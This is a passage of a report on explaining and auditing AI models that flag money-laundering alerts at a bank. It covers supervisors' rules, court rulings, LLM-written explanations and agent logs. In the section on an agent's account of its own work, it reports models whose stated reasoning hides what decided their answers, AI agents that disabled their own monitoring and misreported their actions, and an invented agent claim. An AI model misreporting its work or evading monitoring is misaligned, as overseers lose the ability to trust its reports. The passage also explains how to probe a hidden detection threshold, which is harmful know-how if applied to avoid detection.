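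A random sample can easily miss a fault confined to a short period. Suppose a change to the payment system made 2% of the year's explanations impossible to reproduce, all of them in the month after the change. A random sample of 60 alerts from the whole year would have a 30% chance of missing the fault, but a random sample of 30 from that month would almost certainly reveal it. It is therefore worth drawing extra cases from the period after each change to the model or its data.

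The auditor has to leave these extra cases out when estimating the failure rate for the year. In a related complaint, bunq accused DNB of selecting unrepresentative files. DNB based its case on breaches in four particular files, and it didn't need a representative sample to show that those breaches had occurred. The complaint would be a good objection to an estimate of how often bunq had failed.

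The auditor should also draw the sample personally and check that the list of alerts is complete, because a deleted alert can't appear in a sample of any size. One way to find gaps is to take the reports that the Financial Intelligence Unit received and look for the matching alerts in the bank's records.

### What each level of access allows

How much an auditor can conclude depends on what the bank makes available.

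| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Compare scores, stored explanations and decisions with the customers' transactions | Whether the facts given about K are true, and how often alerts lead to a report | Whether the reasons on the screen are the ones that produced the score |
| Documents | Compare test reports, approvals and change logs with the bank's policy and with each other | Whether the bank had a sound procedure and kept evidence of following it | Whether the test results are correct |
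| The model and its archived data | Rerun scores and explanations, change inputs, recompute features | Whether the bank's results are reproducible and its explanations fit the model's behaviour | Why the bank chose this design, and who accepted its weaknesses |

Most of what Annex IV of the EU's AI Act requires belongs in the middle row. Auditors still need the documents when they have access to the model. An auditor who could only run the example model might discover that it is weak on VAT fraud, but wouldn't learn whether the compliance officers knew this and relied on another control.

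A bank or vendor can also let the auditor submit test customers without handing over the model. The auditor could then enter a copy of K with ordinary amounts and see the score fall, but couldn't examine the training data or the code. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models* argues that auditors can already assess opaque systems effectively with a structured, risk-based approach. This is plausible if auditors disclose what access they had, because "we found no errors" means much less after a document review than after 299 reruns.

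Explanations supplied by the party under audit can mislead, intentionally or not. An auditor should therefore choose the cases, run an explanation method independently and test the result by changing the inputs. This takes technical skill, and Damen, Wiersma and colleagues note in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits* that programming is not an internal auditor's core skill and that some explanation methods are hard to set up. The audit is less independent than it appears if the auditor has to rely on the audited bank's developers to run the tests.

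Damen and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Protiviti, also advise judging an explanation together with the model's performance. In their example, they trained a model to predict which loans would go bad and tested it on 200. It was right about 74% of them, but of the 59 loans it predicted would go bad, 38 were good. An auditor could read a clear and faithful explanation of any of those 38 predictions without realising the prediction was wrong.

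### What supervisors ask for

Few banking supervisors have explicitly required explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, and found that only a couple mentioned it explicitly. But many other requirements are hard to meet with a model that nobody can explain. Documentation has to cover the model's theory, logic, assumptions and limitations, and validators have to judge whether the design is sound. Under the 2011 US guidance, which SR 26-2 has since replaced, staff who used a model were supposed to be able to question its assumptions when the results made no sense.

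The guidelines also require banks to check riskier models more strictly, and complexity raises a model's risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it.

A supervisor can't solve this simply by requiring a method such as SHAP or LIME, because these methods have limitations of their own. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five:

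- An explanation may not represent what the model in fact did.
- A small change in the data can lead to a very different explanation.
- An explanation that holds for one set of data may not hold for a broader one.
- There is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

The lack of an accepted measure is especially awkward for an auditor. The auditor can check whether the bank can reproduce K's score, but has no known correct answer against which to check "82% cash deposits". The auditor can only test what should follow from the explanation, such as whether the score drops to 0.82 when the round amounts are removed.

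Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors extend their guidance beyond the models banks use to calculate their capital, which have received most of the attention so far. Banks would set an explainability standard for each use, with higher standards where errors could do more harm. They would use several explanation methods, since one may not be informative enough for every reader. Developers would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, and supervisors would have to train their staff to assess what banks submit.

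They also point out that it isn't clear what counts as a change to an AI model, particularly one that updates itself as new data arrive. A version number is of little use for reconstruction if the model changes every day, so a bank with such a model would have to archive a copy each time it scored its customers.

The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, recommends plain language for customers and much fuller technical information for auditors and supervisors. That information could include how the insurer collected and processed its data, which features matter most, why it made its technical choices, and how it manages the risks. Auditors should receive enough to assess how effectively the insurer has followed its own policies. Dutch supervisors asked for a similarly wide range of information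 in the interviews by Kuiper and colleagues.

How much to disclose also depends on the risk. An insurer that uses AI to decide which private customers to insure should disclose this, but it will rarely need to disclose a model that processes invoices for its finance team. The paper is advice on existing principles and creates no new requirements.

One of its sample explanations tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. That may be enough for the customer, but an auditor would want to know what the other 10% was, which customers the insurer used for comparison, and on what scale it calculated the percentages.

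*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's federal financial supervisor, OSFI, covers explainability throughout a model's life. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies. OSFI expanded its guidance on explainability after respondents to a consultation asked for more. Under the guideline, the model's owner considers how much explainability the model needs when making the case for it, and the developers work to requirements that can vary with the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. An independent reviewer then confirms that the outputs are explainable enough for the intended use. Before the model goes live, the institution reviews the requirements again and makes sure that explanations reach the right people.

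Two of OSFI's expectations help with reconstruction. An institution's inventory should record each model's version, start date, data sources, approved uses, limitations, reviewer and approver. It should also keep retired models and their documentation for a set period, as a benchmark or fallback. But the inventory covers models, not individual results, so a bank could keep a perfect inventory and still be unable to reconstruct K's alert because nobody had saved K's data or the explanation on the screen.

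### bunq's dispute with the Dutch central bank

Supervisors can also disagree with a bank about whether the law allows its method. bunq gave its new private customers a "regular user profile", built with data analysis and AI. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions* gives some of the profile's limits: an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. bunq assumed that customers within these limits carried a low risk of money laundering, and it asked questions only when someone's behaviour no longer fitted the profile.

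In 2019 DNB ordered bunq to change its customer checks. DNB argued that a bank has to establish why each customer wants an account before opening it, and cannot do so from assumptions about typical customers. It also argued that bunq could not recognise unusual transactions if all its private customers had the same profile.

On 18 October 2022, the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal rejected both arguments. Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed* explains that the law doesn't prescribe how a bank must carry out these checks, and that bunq could base its assessment of a customer's risk on a reasoned assumption. Because the tribunal accepted how bunq gathered information, it also rejected DNB's objection to the monitoring that relied on that information.

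bunq did not win on every point. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists the breaches that the tribunal upheld, which concerned the source of customers' money, the identity of companies' ultimate owners, and extra checks on politically exposed persons. DNB also acknowledged that the tribunal had found several other alleged breaches insufficiently substantiated, so the supervisor needed better evidence too.

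The tribunal decided whether bunq's method was lawful, not how well bunq had to explain its results, so the ruling shouldn't be read as permission to use opaque models. The limits that Allen & Overy mention are also easy to check, since anyone can see whether a customer made 160 payments in a month.

By the time of the ruling, DNB was already examining the files it had requested that summer. In May 2025 it fined bunq €2.6 million. According to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), bunq had not followed up sufficiently on warning signs in four high-risk files. It also couldn't show why it had reported transactions in one case but not similar transactions in another. bunq objected that poor records don't by themselves breach the duty to investigate customers. DNB dismissed the objection in October 2025, and bunq appealed the following month.

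Banks therefore have considerable freedom to choose a method, but they need records to defend how they use it. If K's bank reports K but closes the alert on another market trader with similar deposits, the two files should show why the bank treated them differently.

### Strict explainability or better results

Suppose a developer offers K's bank a neural network that would lead to 360 reports a month instead of 300 from the same 2,000 alerts. The bank could explain the network's scores only roughly.

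There are good reasons to refuse it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Swiss supervisor FINMA's concern that nobody can critically assess results they can't understand, explain or reproduce. IAIS warns that unlawful patterns may go unnoticed. The higher number of reports doesn't remove these concerns, because K's bank measures success by its own investigators' decisions. The network might find more of the money laundering those investigators already recognise and none of the kinds they overlook. Complexity may also bring little benefit. OSFI and the Global Risk Institute's forum concluded that complex models don't always predict better, and the bank's present model leads to only ten more reports a month than a much simpler one.

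But refusing the network would also mean losing 60 reports a month, or 720 a year. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that banning such models could prevent banks from managing their risks effectively. A strict rule may also achieve less than it seems to, since a bank could satisfy it with a list of SHAP values that has all five limitations above.

As a compromise, they propose letting supervisors waive part of the explainability standard. The model would have to perform unambiguously and significantly better than simpler ones, and fall only slightly short of the standard. How risky its use is would matter too. The bank would then need safeguards:

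- frequent tests of whether the model's results are stable, including tests by outsiders;
- continuous monitoring, with stronger controls on data and more human oversight;
- "circuit breakers" that stop the model automatically in extreme situations;
- a plan for withdrawing the model quickly if it turns out to have a serious flaw.

For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest tighter limits, such as allowing complex models only for certain types of risk. The IAIS likewise accepts safeguards where a full explanation isn't possible, but recommends considering a simpler model if the risks are high. It also suggests using the complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one.

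The network could well pass the test of performing better than the current model. Suppose both models find the same 260 customers, the network alone finds another 100, and the current model alone finds another 40. Two equally good models would almost never differ this much by chance.

Human oversight is probably the weakest safeguard. In the experiments described earlier, people often followed wrong advice, and an investigator who can't see why a customer scored high has little basis for overruling the model. Outside tests and a quick way to switch the model off depend less on one person's alertness.

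The case for an opaque model is stronger when the bank soon learns of the model's mistakes, as it usually does with card fraud but not with money laundering. It is also stronger when the network only raises alerts, because an investigator still examines K's account and writes down a reason that an auditor can check without the model. If the network closes alerts automatically, nobody writes down a reason, and an auditor could have only an explanation of the score. K's bank should not let the network close alerts, but could reasonably let it raise them, provided the bank kept sampling below the threshold and ran the old model alongside for a while.

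### Duties on frontier AI developers

Supervisors can demand files from a bank and fine it. In the US, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, have only recently come under comparable duties, through state laws.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of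 large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A published framework is a company's own description of its precautions, and outsiders can check it only against the conduct they can see. Incident reports add evidence of failures, but only those the company has noticed. New York's shorter deadline gives the authorities an earlier warning, though a report after three days will probably contain less analysis than one after two weeks. Whistleblowers can provide evidence that the company would rather not disclose, but auditors can't rely on them when planning an audit.

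The Illinois audits will add a regular check by someone other than the developer. How much they establish will depend on the auditors' access, as at K's bank. Auditors who only read documents can tell whether a company kept evidence of following its framework. They would have to repeat some of the company's safety tests on the model to find out whether those tests gave the right results.

These laws concern the developer's safety precautions, not the reasons for a particular output. A bank that builds a frontier model into its alert system would itself still have to save the model version, inputs and output for each case.

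## Using a language model to write the explanation

K's bank explains alerts with a fixed template that a program fills in with each customer's figures. A language model, which generates text from written instructions, could reword the computed reasons for an alert so that other readers understand them. It could also draft the case narrative, the written account of an investigation. This account goes into K's file and, if the bank reports K, to the Financial Intelligence Unit. The model could also work as an agent, a program that looks up K's payments, follows the money to other accounts, recommends a decision and then describes what it did.

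The text will probably read well in all three cases, whether or not it is true, so the bank needs something to check it against.

| Task | What the bank can check the text against | What that can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the reasons for an alert | The stored contributions and K's figures | Whether the wording gives a false impression |
| Drafting the case narrative | Payments, K's file, earlier cases, the investigator's notes | Whether the facts justify a report |
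| Investigating as an agent | The log of the agent's actions | Why the agent reached its conclusion |

### Rewording the reasons for an alert

Few people can tell what a contribution of 5.75 from cash deposits means. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models to put such results into everyday language for non-experts, after developers have computed the reasons and users have helped to refine them. Some evidence suggests that this makes explanations easier to understand. In *NEURON* (2026), a study of a clinical system, a language model's narratives scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.56 for SHAP values alone. The narratives covered 94% of the total SHAP weight, but a text can have high coverage and still omit something the result depended on. A text about K that left out the round amounts, on which the alert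 also depended, would still cover 82% of the weight.

Careful instructions don't guarantee a correct explanation. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a small language model the main factors behind a credit model's estimate that an applicant had a 94% risk of default, including whether each factor raised or lowered the risk. The language model wrote that the applicant's age, income and purpose for borrowing raised the risk, but according to the attributions all three lowered it. It also left out the size of the loan, which was by far the largest contributor. This single case can't show how often such errors happen.

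He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, checked 100 texts that each covered four features. The texts gave 99% of the values, 96% of the directions and 90% of the ranks correctly, but 31 texts contained at least one error. The researchers had picked the worst of four runs, so 31% isn't a typical rate. But a bank should ask a supplier what share of whole texts is correct, because many explanations can contain an error even when 96% of individual items are right. Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, tested three models small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers. Between 22% and 41% of the models' explanations were faulty.

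The most detailed figures come from Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They had five language models each explain 400 unfavourable decisions in credit, employment and education. Every explanation had to cover the three most important features.

| Model | Values right | Directions right | Ranks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
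| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The more expensive models were more accurate, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better than any of these five. But even if 98.6% of directions are right, K's bank would get about 84 reversed directions a month from 2,000 texts with three reasons each. The bank might also prefer a small model that it can run itself, to avoid sending customers' data to another company.

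In 86% of the cases where the language model reversed the direction of a feature's effect, it presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason against them. GPT-4o mini did this with one to five years of work experience in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men in the data had experience in that range, so the model got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of the women, compared with 70% of the men. Hiding people's sex from the model didn't solve the problem, because the error depended on their work experience.

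An alert is also bad news for the customer, so the part of the explanation most at risk is probably a "reason against an alert", such as regular payments to government agencies. K's bank should also compare error rates between groups, such as customers born abroad and everyone else.

#### Four steps for checking the text

The bank first uses a program to give the language model the reasons, directions and figures from the record saved with the alert, and nothing else about the customer. The program leaves out K's occupation because the alert model doesn't use it. In tests by Van den Bulck and colleagues, three of the five language models brought students' health into some explanations, although the instructions stated that health had played no part in the prediction.

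Next, the bank writes a template of perhaps five permitted claims: the main reason for the alert, any other reason the alert depended on, a reason against the alert, a comparison with other customers, and the share of similar alerts that led to a report. The language model chooses words that suit the reader, but it has to label each sentence with the claim it expresses. The program can insert the figures afterwards, so the model doesn't have to copy amounts such as €46,200.

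The third step is to compare the text with the record automatically. An ordinary program can compare every number, but it can't reliably tell from free text whether a reason raised or lowered the score. A second language model therefore lists the reasons in the text and their directions, without access to the right answers, and the program compares this list with the record. Pratama and Tseng recommend three tests: the text includes only reasons from the record, every direction matches, and the largest contributor is included. For K's bank, the text should also include every reason the alert depended on. If the text fails any test, the reader gets the fixed template instead.

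Finally, people read a random sample of the texts that passed, to look for errors that the program can't detect.

Suppose the team coordinator wants K's alert explained in full sentences for a new colleague. This paragraph is correct:

> K made 31 cash deposits totalling €46,200 over the past three months, while half of all customers deposited less than €200 in cash. This was the main reason for the alert. Ten of K's 11 deposits last month were multiples of €500. These round amounts also raised the score, and without them there would have been no alert.

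This one is subtly wrong:

> K made 31 cash deposits totalling €46,200 over the past three months, while half of all customers paid in less than €200. This was the main reason for the alert. Ten of K's 11 deposits last month were multiples of €500. Such a steady pattern is typical of regular takings and counted slightly in K's favour.

Every figure in the second paragraph is right, and both reasons appear in the right order. Comparing the directions catches the error, because the second model lists round amounts as lowering the score, while the record shows a contribution of +1.25. Without that comparison, the new colleague might read the round amounts as a sign of innocence and close the alert.

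Suppose the last sentence were instead "These round amounts also raised the score, because K was trying to avoid attention." The figures and directions would be right, but the record contains nothing about K's intentions. The claim isn't on the permitted list, but if the language model had labelled the sentence as an ordinary reason for the alert, perhaps only a human reader would notice the error.

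#### How reliable the checks are

The second model also makes mistakes. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of its lists by hand, and 94 were fully correct. Mermigkis and colleagues gave the checking model the harder task of accepting or rejecting the whole explanation. Their best pair of models correctly judged 95% of 940 texts. Their published scores imply that the checking model accepted about 27 of the 209 faulty ones. At the same rate, about 57 faulty texts a month would get past the check at K's bank.

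Sending the errors back for correction helps. When He and Martens had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check and revise the 100 texts, the number with errors fell from 30 to 3. (The automatic check had earlier counted 31 faulty texts rather than 30, so it is not fully reliable.) But when they added an agent to make the texts flow better, between 25 and 28 still had errors. Some of the agent's suggestions grouped similar features or changed the direction of a feature's effect to match common sense. A bank should therefore make any stylistic changes before the final comparison with the record.

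Reviewers can estimate how many faulty explanations get through by reading a random sample. As with the auditor's sample of alerts, finding no errors in 299 texts would rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. At three minutes per text, this takes about 15 hours, which is reasonable before a new language model goes into use.

The fixed template still seems the better choice for the investigator's own screen. It needs none of these checks, and in the energy-forecast experiment described earlier, fluent text raised confidence without improving accuracy. A language model is more useful where one template can't suit everyone, for example to explain the same alert to a trainee or to a colleague in another country.

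### Drafting the case narrative

A case narrative covers the whole investigation, so the stored contributions aren't enough to check it. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes the records a bank can have for each alert: the rule or score that triggered it, the payments with their times and counterparties, the customer's file, and earlier cases with their outcomes. The bank can require every factual sentence in a draft to cite one of these records. A program can then confirm that the record exists and that the amounts and dates match, but someone still has to judge whether the record supports the sentence.

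Reports on cyberattacks present a similar problem, and *DeepFaith* (2026) sorts the errors that language models make in them. Four of its five types apply easily to K. (The fifth is naming the wrong stage of an attack.)

| Type of error | Example in a draft about K | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented event | "K could not explain the deposits by telephone", although nobody called | Look for the call in the contact log |
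| Wrong time | The draft puts last month's round deposits in January | Compare the dates with the payments |
| Missing evidence | The draft omits that K's declared turnover was a third of the cash | Compare the draft with a list of facts it must contain |
| Wrong rationale | "We report K because of payments abroad", although the investigator's reason was the turnover | Compare the draft with the investigator's note |

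The last check works only if the investigator writes down the reason before seeing the draft. Otherwise the investigator approves a reason the language model wrote, and the bank has no independent record of why it reported K.

Developers often divide the work between several agents. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes one agent that drafts the narrative for an investigator to review and another that validates it using a coherence score and rule-based checks of regulatory requirements. The coherence score can't replace a comparison with the payments, because a coherent story can include an invented telephone call. A worked example from OpenAI uses one agent for the analysis and an optional second one for the draft. This lets the bank check the list of findings before they become part of a persuasive story.

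#### A test of 14 models

A draft can also be accurate in every detail and support the wrong decision. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports the results of L1 AML Bench, a December 2026 benchmark that tests language models on the first investigation of an anti-money-laundering (AML) alert. Bretton AI gave 14 models 79 cases. To pass a case, a model had to decide correctly whether to escalate it and produce an accurate record that would stand up to scrutiny.

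Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate, at 43%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (40%), Claude Opus 5.5 (37%), GPT-6 Astra (34%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (33%). In 24 of the 79 cases, no model passed. The average pass rate was 13% in cases with ten or more counterparties.

Across all attempts, the models made the same decision as human analysts 65% of the time, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for reasoning and documentation. More than half of the right decisions therefore came with an inadequate record. An auditor at K's bank would have trouble defending those decisions.

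For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of the wrong decisions were errors of judgement rather than data. The models could identify warning signs and still draw the wrong conclusion. Citations are therefore of limited help, because they let a reader find a false payment but not a poor judgement about genuine payments.

Eight of the models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless cases. This is worrying because, in the phishing experiment described earlier, analysts checked less carefully when an agent had cleared an email. If a model wrongly recommends closing K's alert, the investigator may not check carefully enough to catch the mistake.

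Bretton sells AI services to banks, so it could profit if banks conclude that they need specialist help. The reference decisions came from human analysts, who can also be wrong about money laundering. A bank would have to score its own staff's files by the same rules before concluding that they do better. Models are improving quickly, so the 43% figure may soon be out of date.

*Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong* (O'Donoghue, 2026) describes an earlier test with a similar result. The evaluation company Cove Labs tested models from four leading providers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts, and even the best model gave the wrong risk rating in a third of cases.

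K's bank could reasonably use a language model to assemble the facts and leave the decision to the investigator. This would save time only if checking the citations takes less time than writing the narrative, which is more likely for K's 31 deposits than for a case with many counterparties. *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* (Karataev, 2026) argues that success in this work depends increasingly on recognising when not to trust a machine's output, and less on getting information faster. US banks have to set their own standard for this, because the 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative AI.

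### An agent's account of its own work

An agent that investigates K's alert can finish by describing what it looked at, what it found and why it recommends a report. The bank can check the findings against K's payments, as with any draft. The description also raises the questions of whether the agent did what it describes and whether the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the recommendation.

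The reasons a language model gives for its own recommendation are harder to check. Developers can check a reworded explanation against the contributions they have already computed, but they have no stored list of what led a language model to recommend a report. They have to test the stated reasons by changing something in the input and seeing what happens to the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models the same questions with and without a hint at the answer, and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old, so these rates may not apply to the models a bank would use today. But the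 results show that a detailed chain of reasoning can omit what decided the answer.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) makes a similar comparison for financial decisions. It compares a language model's stated reasons for its credit predictions with SHAP values for the same predictions, and treats a mismatch as a warning sign. SHAP has its own weaknesses, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the stated reason is wrong. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) asks language models whether a feature's effect on a task is positive, neutral or negative in general. The answer can't explain a single case, because a model might correctly associate round amounts with money laundering in general and still have recommended reporting K for another reason.

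K's bank could run its own test by giving the agent K's file twice, once as it is and once with an added note that a senior colleague considers K harmless. Suppose the agent recommends a report the first time and closing the alert the second time, but explains the closure only by the seasonal nature of K's trade. It has then left the note out of its explanation. Because an agent's answers can vary from run to run, the bank should repeat each version several times before drawing a conclusion.

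A model can also give a false account of its own actions. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had done so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

It may eventually be possible to check an agent's reasons by examining the model's internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic writes that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is becoming practical. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A bank would also need someone to check the translation, because it is itself generated text, and a bank that uses a model through another company's service usually can't see the model's internal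 activity.

#### Why the log comes first

The bank should therefore treat the log of the agent's actions as the primary record, and the agent's description of them as a claim to check. For each step, the log should contain the time, the model version, the instructions, the query or command, the result, and any human approval. The systems that carry out the agent's requests should write the log, and the agent should not be able to change it or turn off logging.

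Suppose the agent writes that it compared K's deposits with the same month last year and found a similar pattern. The log contains only one query for K's deposits, covering January to March 2026. The agent never looked at last year's deposits, so its claim is false, even though it sounds plausible. An investigator who relied on it might close the alert.

The bank can check each record against the other. A statement with no matching entry in the log has no support. An entry that the agent doesn't mention may be unimportant, or it may be evidence against the recommendation. *AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace stolen cryptocurrency, shows how to measure such omissions. The agents tie each transfer they report to a record in the data, and the researchers count the relevant transfers an agent retrieved and those it included in its final answer. The difference is the number of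 relevant transfers the agent found but left out.

The log matters more in long investigations. The largest case in *AMLBench*, the theft from the exchange Bybit, has about 2.62 million transfer records. When an agent's working text reaches 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the system condenses it so that the agent can continue. The agent then works from the shortened text, so its final account may lack steps that the log still contains.

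Even a complete log doesn't show why the agent recommended a report. To learn whether the agent would treat another customer with similar deposits the same way, the bank has to change the input and run the agent again. If the agent's explanation doesn't match the log, the bank should keep both in K's file, because an auditor may later want to know how often the agent's explanations were wrong.

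## Deciding what to withhold and from whom

By the time K's bank files a report, its file on K contains the score, the reasons for it, the investigator's notes and perhaps an agent's log. The bank has to keep some of this from K, and some employees should see less than others. A reason for withholding one part of an explanation rarely justifies withholding the rest, so it is easy to withhold too much.

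### How far each reason goes

If K is laundering money and learns about the report, K can empty the account before the police act. The bank therefore has to hide that it is analysing K's transactions or has reported them, but not the transactions themselves, which K can see on any bank statement.

Customers can also use an explanation to avoid detection next time. From the counterfactual for K, "If K's deposits had been in ordinary amounts, there would have been no alert", a launderer would learn to pay in €1,480 instead of €1,500. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a limit. Suppose a bank has a secret cash limit somewhere below €10,000 and tells anyone who asks whether a deposit raised an alert. A gang could try €5,000, then €2,500 or €7,500 depending on the answer, and keep halving the remaining range. After ten deposits it would know the limit to within €10, because 10,000 / 2^10 ≈ 9.8.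 Probing a model with 31 features would take many more attempts, but a gang with many accounts can combine the answers.

This is a strong argument for hiding thresholds, exact weights and features that are easy to change. It is weaker for hiding the fact that the bank compares cash deposits with turnover, because K would have to declare more turnover, and probably pay tax on it, to remove a mismatch.

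Staff can game a system too, which is why one Dutch bank in the interviews by Kuiper and colleagues deliberately gave its mortgage staff no detailed insight into a simple model. An employee who knows that a slightly higher income turns an amber result green may be tempted to round a figure up. But this is a reason to withhold explanations only from people who can influence the inputs and gain from the result. K's investigator can't change K's deposits, so the bank has no such reason to hide the explanation of the alert. Mortgage staff who can't see why an application is amber are also less likely to notice a typing error. The bank could show them the main reason once the inputs are locked, and look for suspicious numbers of applications that end up just above a cut-off.

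Protecting other people's data usually justifies removing a few details. If a transfer from another customer under investigation had helped trigger K's alert, the bank would have to withhold that customer's situation from K, but not K's own deposits. Trade secrets can justify withholding a vendor's formula, but under a recital of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, protecting them should not lead to a refusal of all information.

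A score can also bias someone who is supposed to judge a case independently. To avoid this, the bank only has to delay the information until the investigator, or a colleague reviewing the decision, has recorded a first view. Both should then see everything, because otherwise they can't explain why they disagree with the model.

### What K can ask for

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, K can ask the bank for a copy of K's personal data. If the bank makes a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 23 lets EU or national law restrict these rights, for instance to prevent crime, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

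The District Court of The Hague applied these rules to bunq's transaction monitoring on 9 September 2024, in a case separate from the bank's 2022 dispute with its supervisor. The customer was Brenno de Winter, a cybersecurity expert and privacy activist, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. According to A&O Shearman's *The Dutch Hague Court upholds Bunq's decision in GDPR data access case*, bunq's system flagged one of de Winter's payments, and the bank asked for documents about the source of his income. It blocked his accounts before the deadline, then unblocked them the day he sent the documents.

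When de Winter asked for his data, bunq gave him a good deal, including his risk score and the number of payments he had made. It also told him that a flagged payment had prompted the investigation. It refused to explain the reasons further or describe the logic of its monitoring system.

The court found that bunq had made no automated decision and therefore had no duty to explain the system's logic. According to the key paragraph, quoted in *De belangrijkste ontwikkelingen van afgelopen jaar* (Zwenne, 2024), an algorithm produces the flag without human intervention, but the flag has no consequences until someone acts on it. A bunq employee had decided to start the investigation, and employees had carried out every later step.

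De Winter's remaining request, for information about the investigation itself, didn't depend on automation. The court let bunq rely on a Dutch exception for preventing crime and gave that purpose more weight than de Winter's interest in knowing why bunq had investigated him. It also noted that he had some explanation, since he knew a payment was the cause and could look through all his payments.

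K's bank shouldn't read too much into this ruling. The court relied on bunq's account of how its employees worked, and de Winter has announced an appeal. He argues that bunq also uses algorithms to classify customers by risk, which would go further than flagging payments.

### When a flag is itself a decision

Two months earlier, the District Court of Amsterdam had ruled against Twitter in a case that Zwenne compares with de Winter's. Twitter's system had made a user's account harder to find after detecting certain words. Twitter argued that people had set the system's parameters, but the court asked whether a person had taken part in the decision to restrict this account, and nobody had. At bunq, by contrast, an employee was involved before the flag had any consequences.

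The Dutch data protection authority takes a broader view of what counts as a decision. In advice published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the upper house of parliament, it treats selecting a tax return for manual review as a decision based on profiling. Whether the prohibition on automated decisions applies then depends on how much the selection affects the person. According to Zwenne, a light, expected check is not a significant effect, but a greater chance of serious consequences can be. Long-lasting effects and effects that carry over into other contexts can also be significant.

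By this standard, an alert on K that an investigator closes the same day probably isn't significant. The bank would have a weaker case if the alert automatically raised K's risk rating and other departments used that rating for years.

Human involvement also has to have a real influence on the decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. At K's bank, investigators close 85% of alerts without a report, which is good evidence that they don't simply follow the model. It would be harder for a bank to argue this if its staff confirmed almost every account block its system proposed.

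### What changes in July 2027

Article 76 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), which applies from 10 July 2027, allows banks to make decisions using automated processes or AI. A person must play a meaningful part in any decision to refuse or end a customer relationship, or to change how closely the bank checks a customer. The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report to the Financial Intelligence Unit.

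This right applies even when a decision isn't solely automated, so a bank can't avoid explaining why it closed an account by pointing out that an employee approved the closure. It is less clear whether raising an alert counts as a decision.

The exception for reports is firm. According to the recitals, restricting access to information related to a report may be justified because access would seriously undermine the fight against money laundering. A separate article forbids banks to tell customers that they are assessing, or have assessed, transactions for a possible report. The ban therefore continues after the bank has cleared a customer, when there may no longer be a suspect to tip off. It could also make it riskier for a bank to tell a customer, as bunq did, that a flagged payment had prompted its questions.

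### Why credit applicants can learn more

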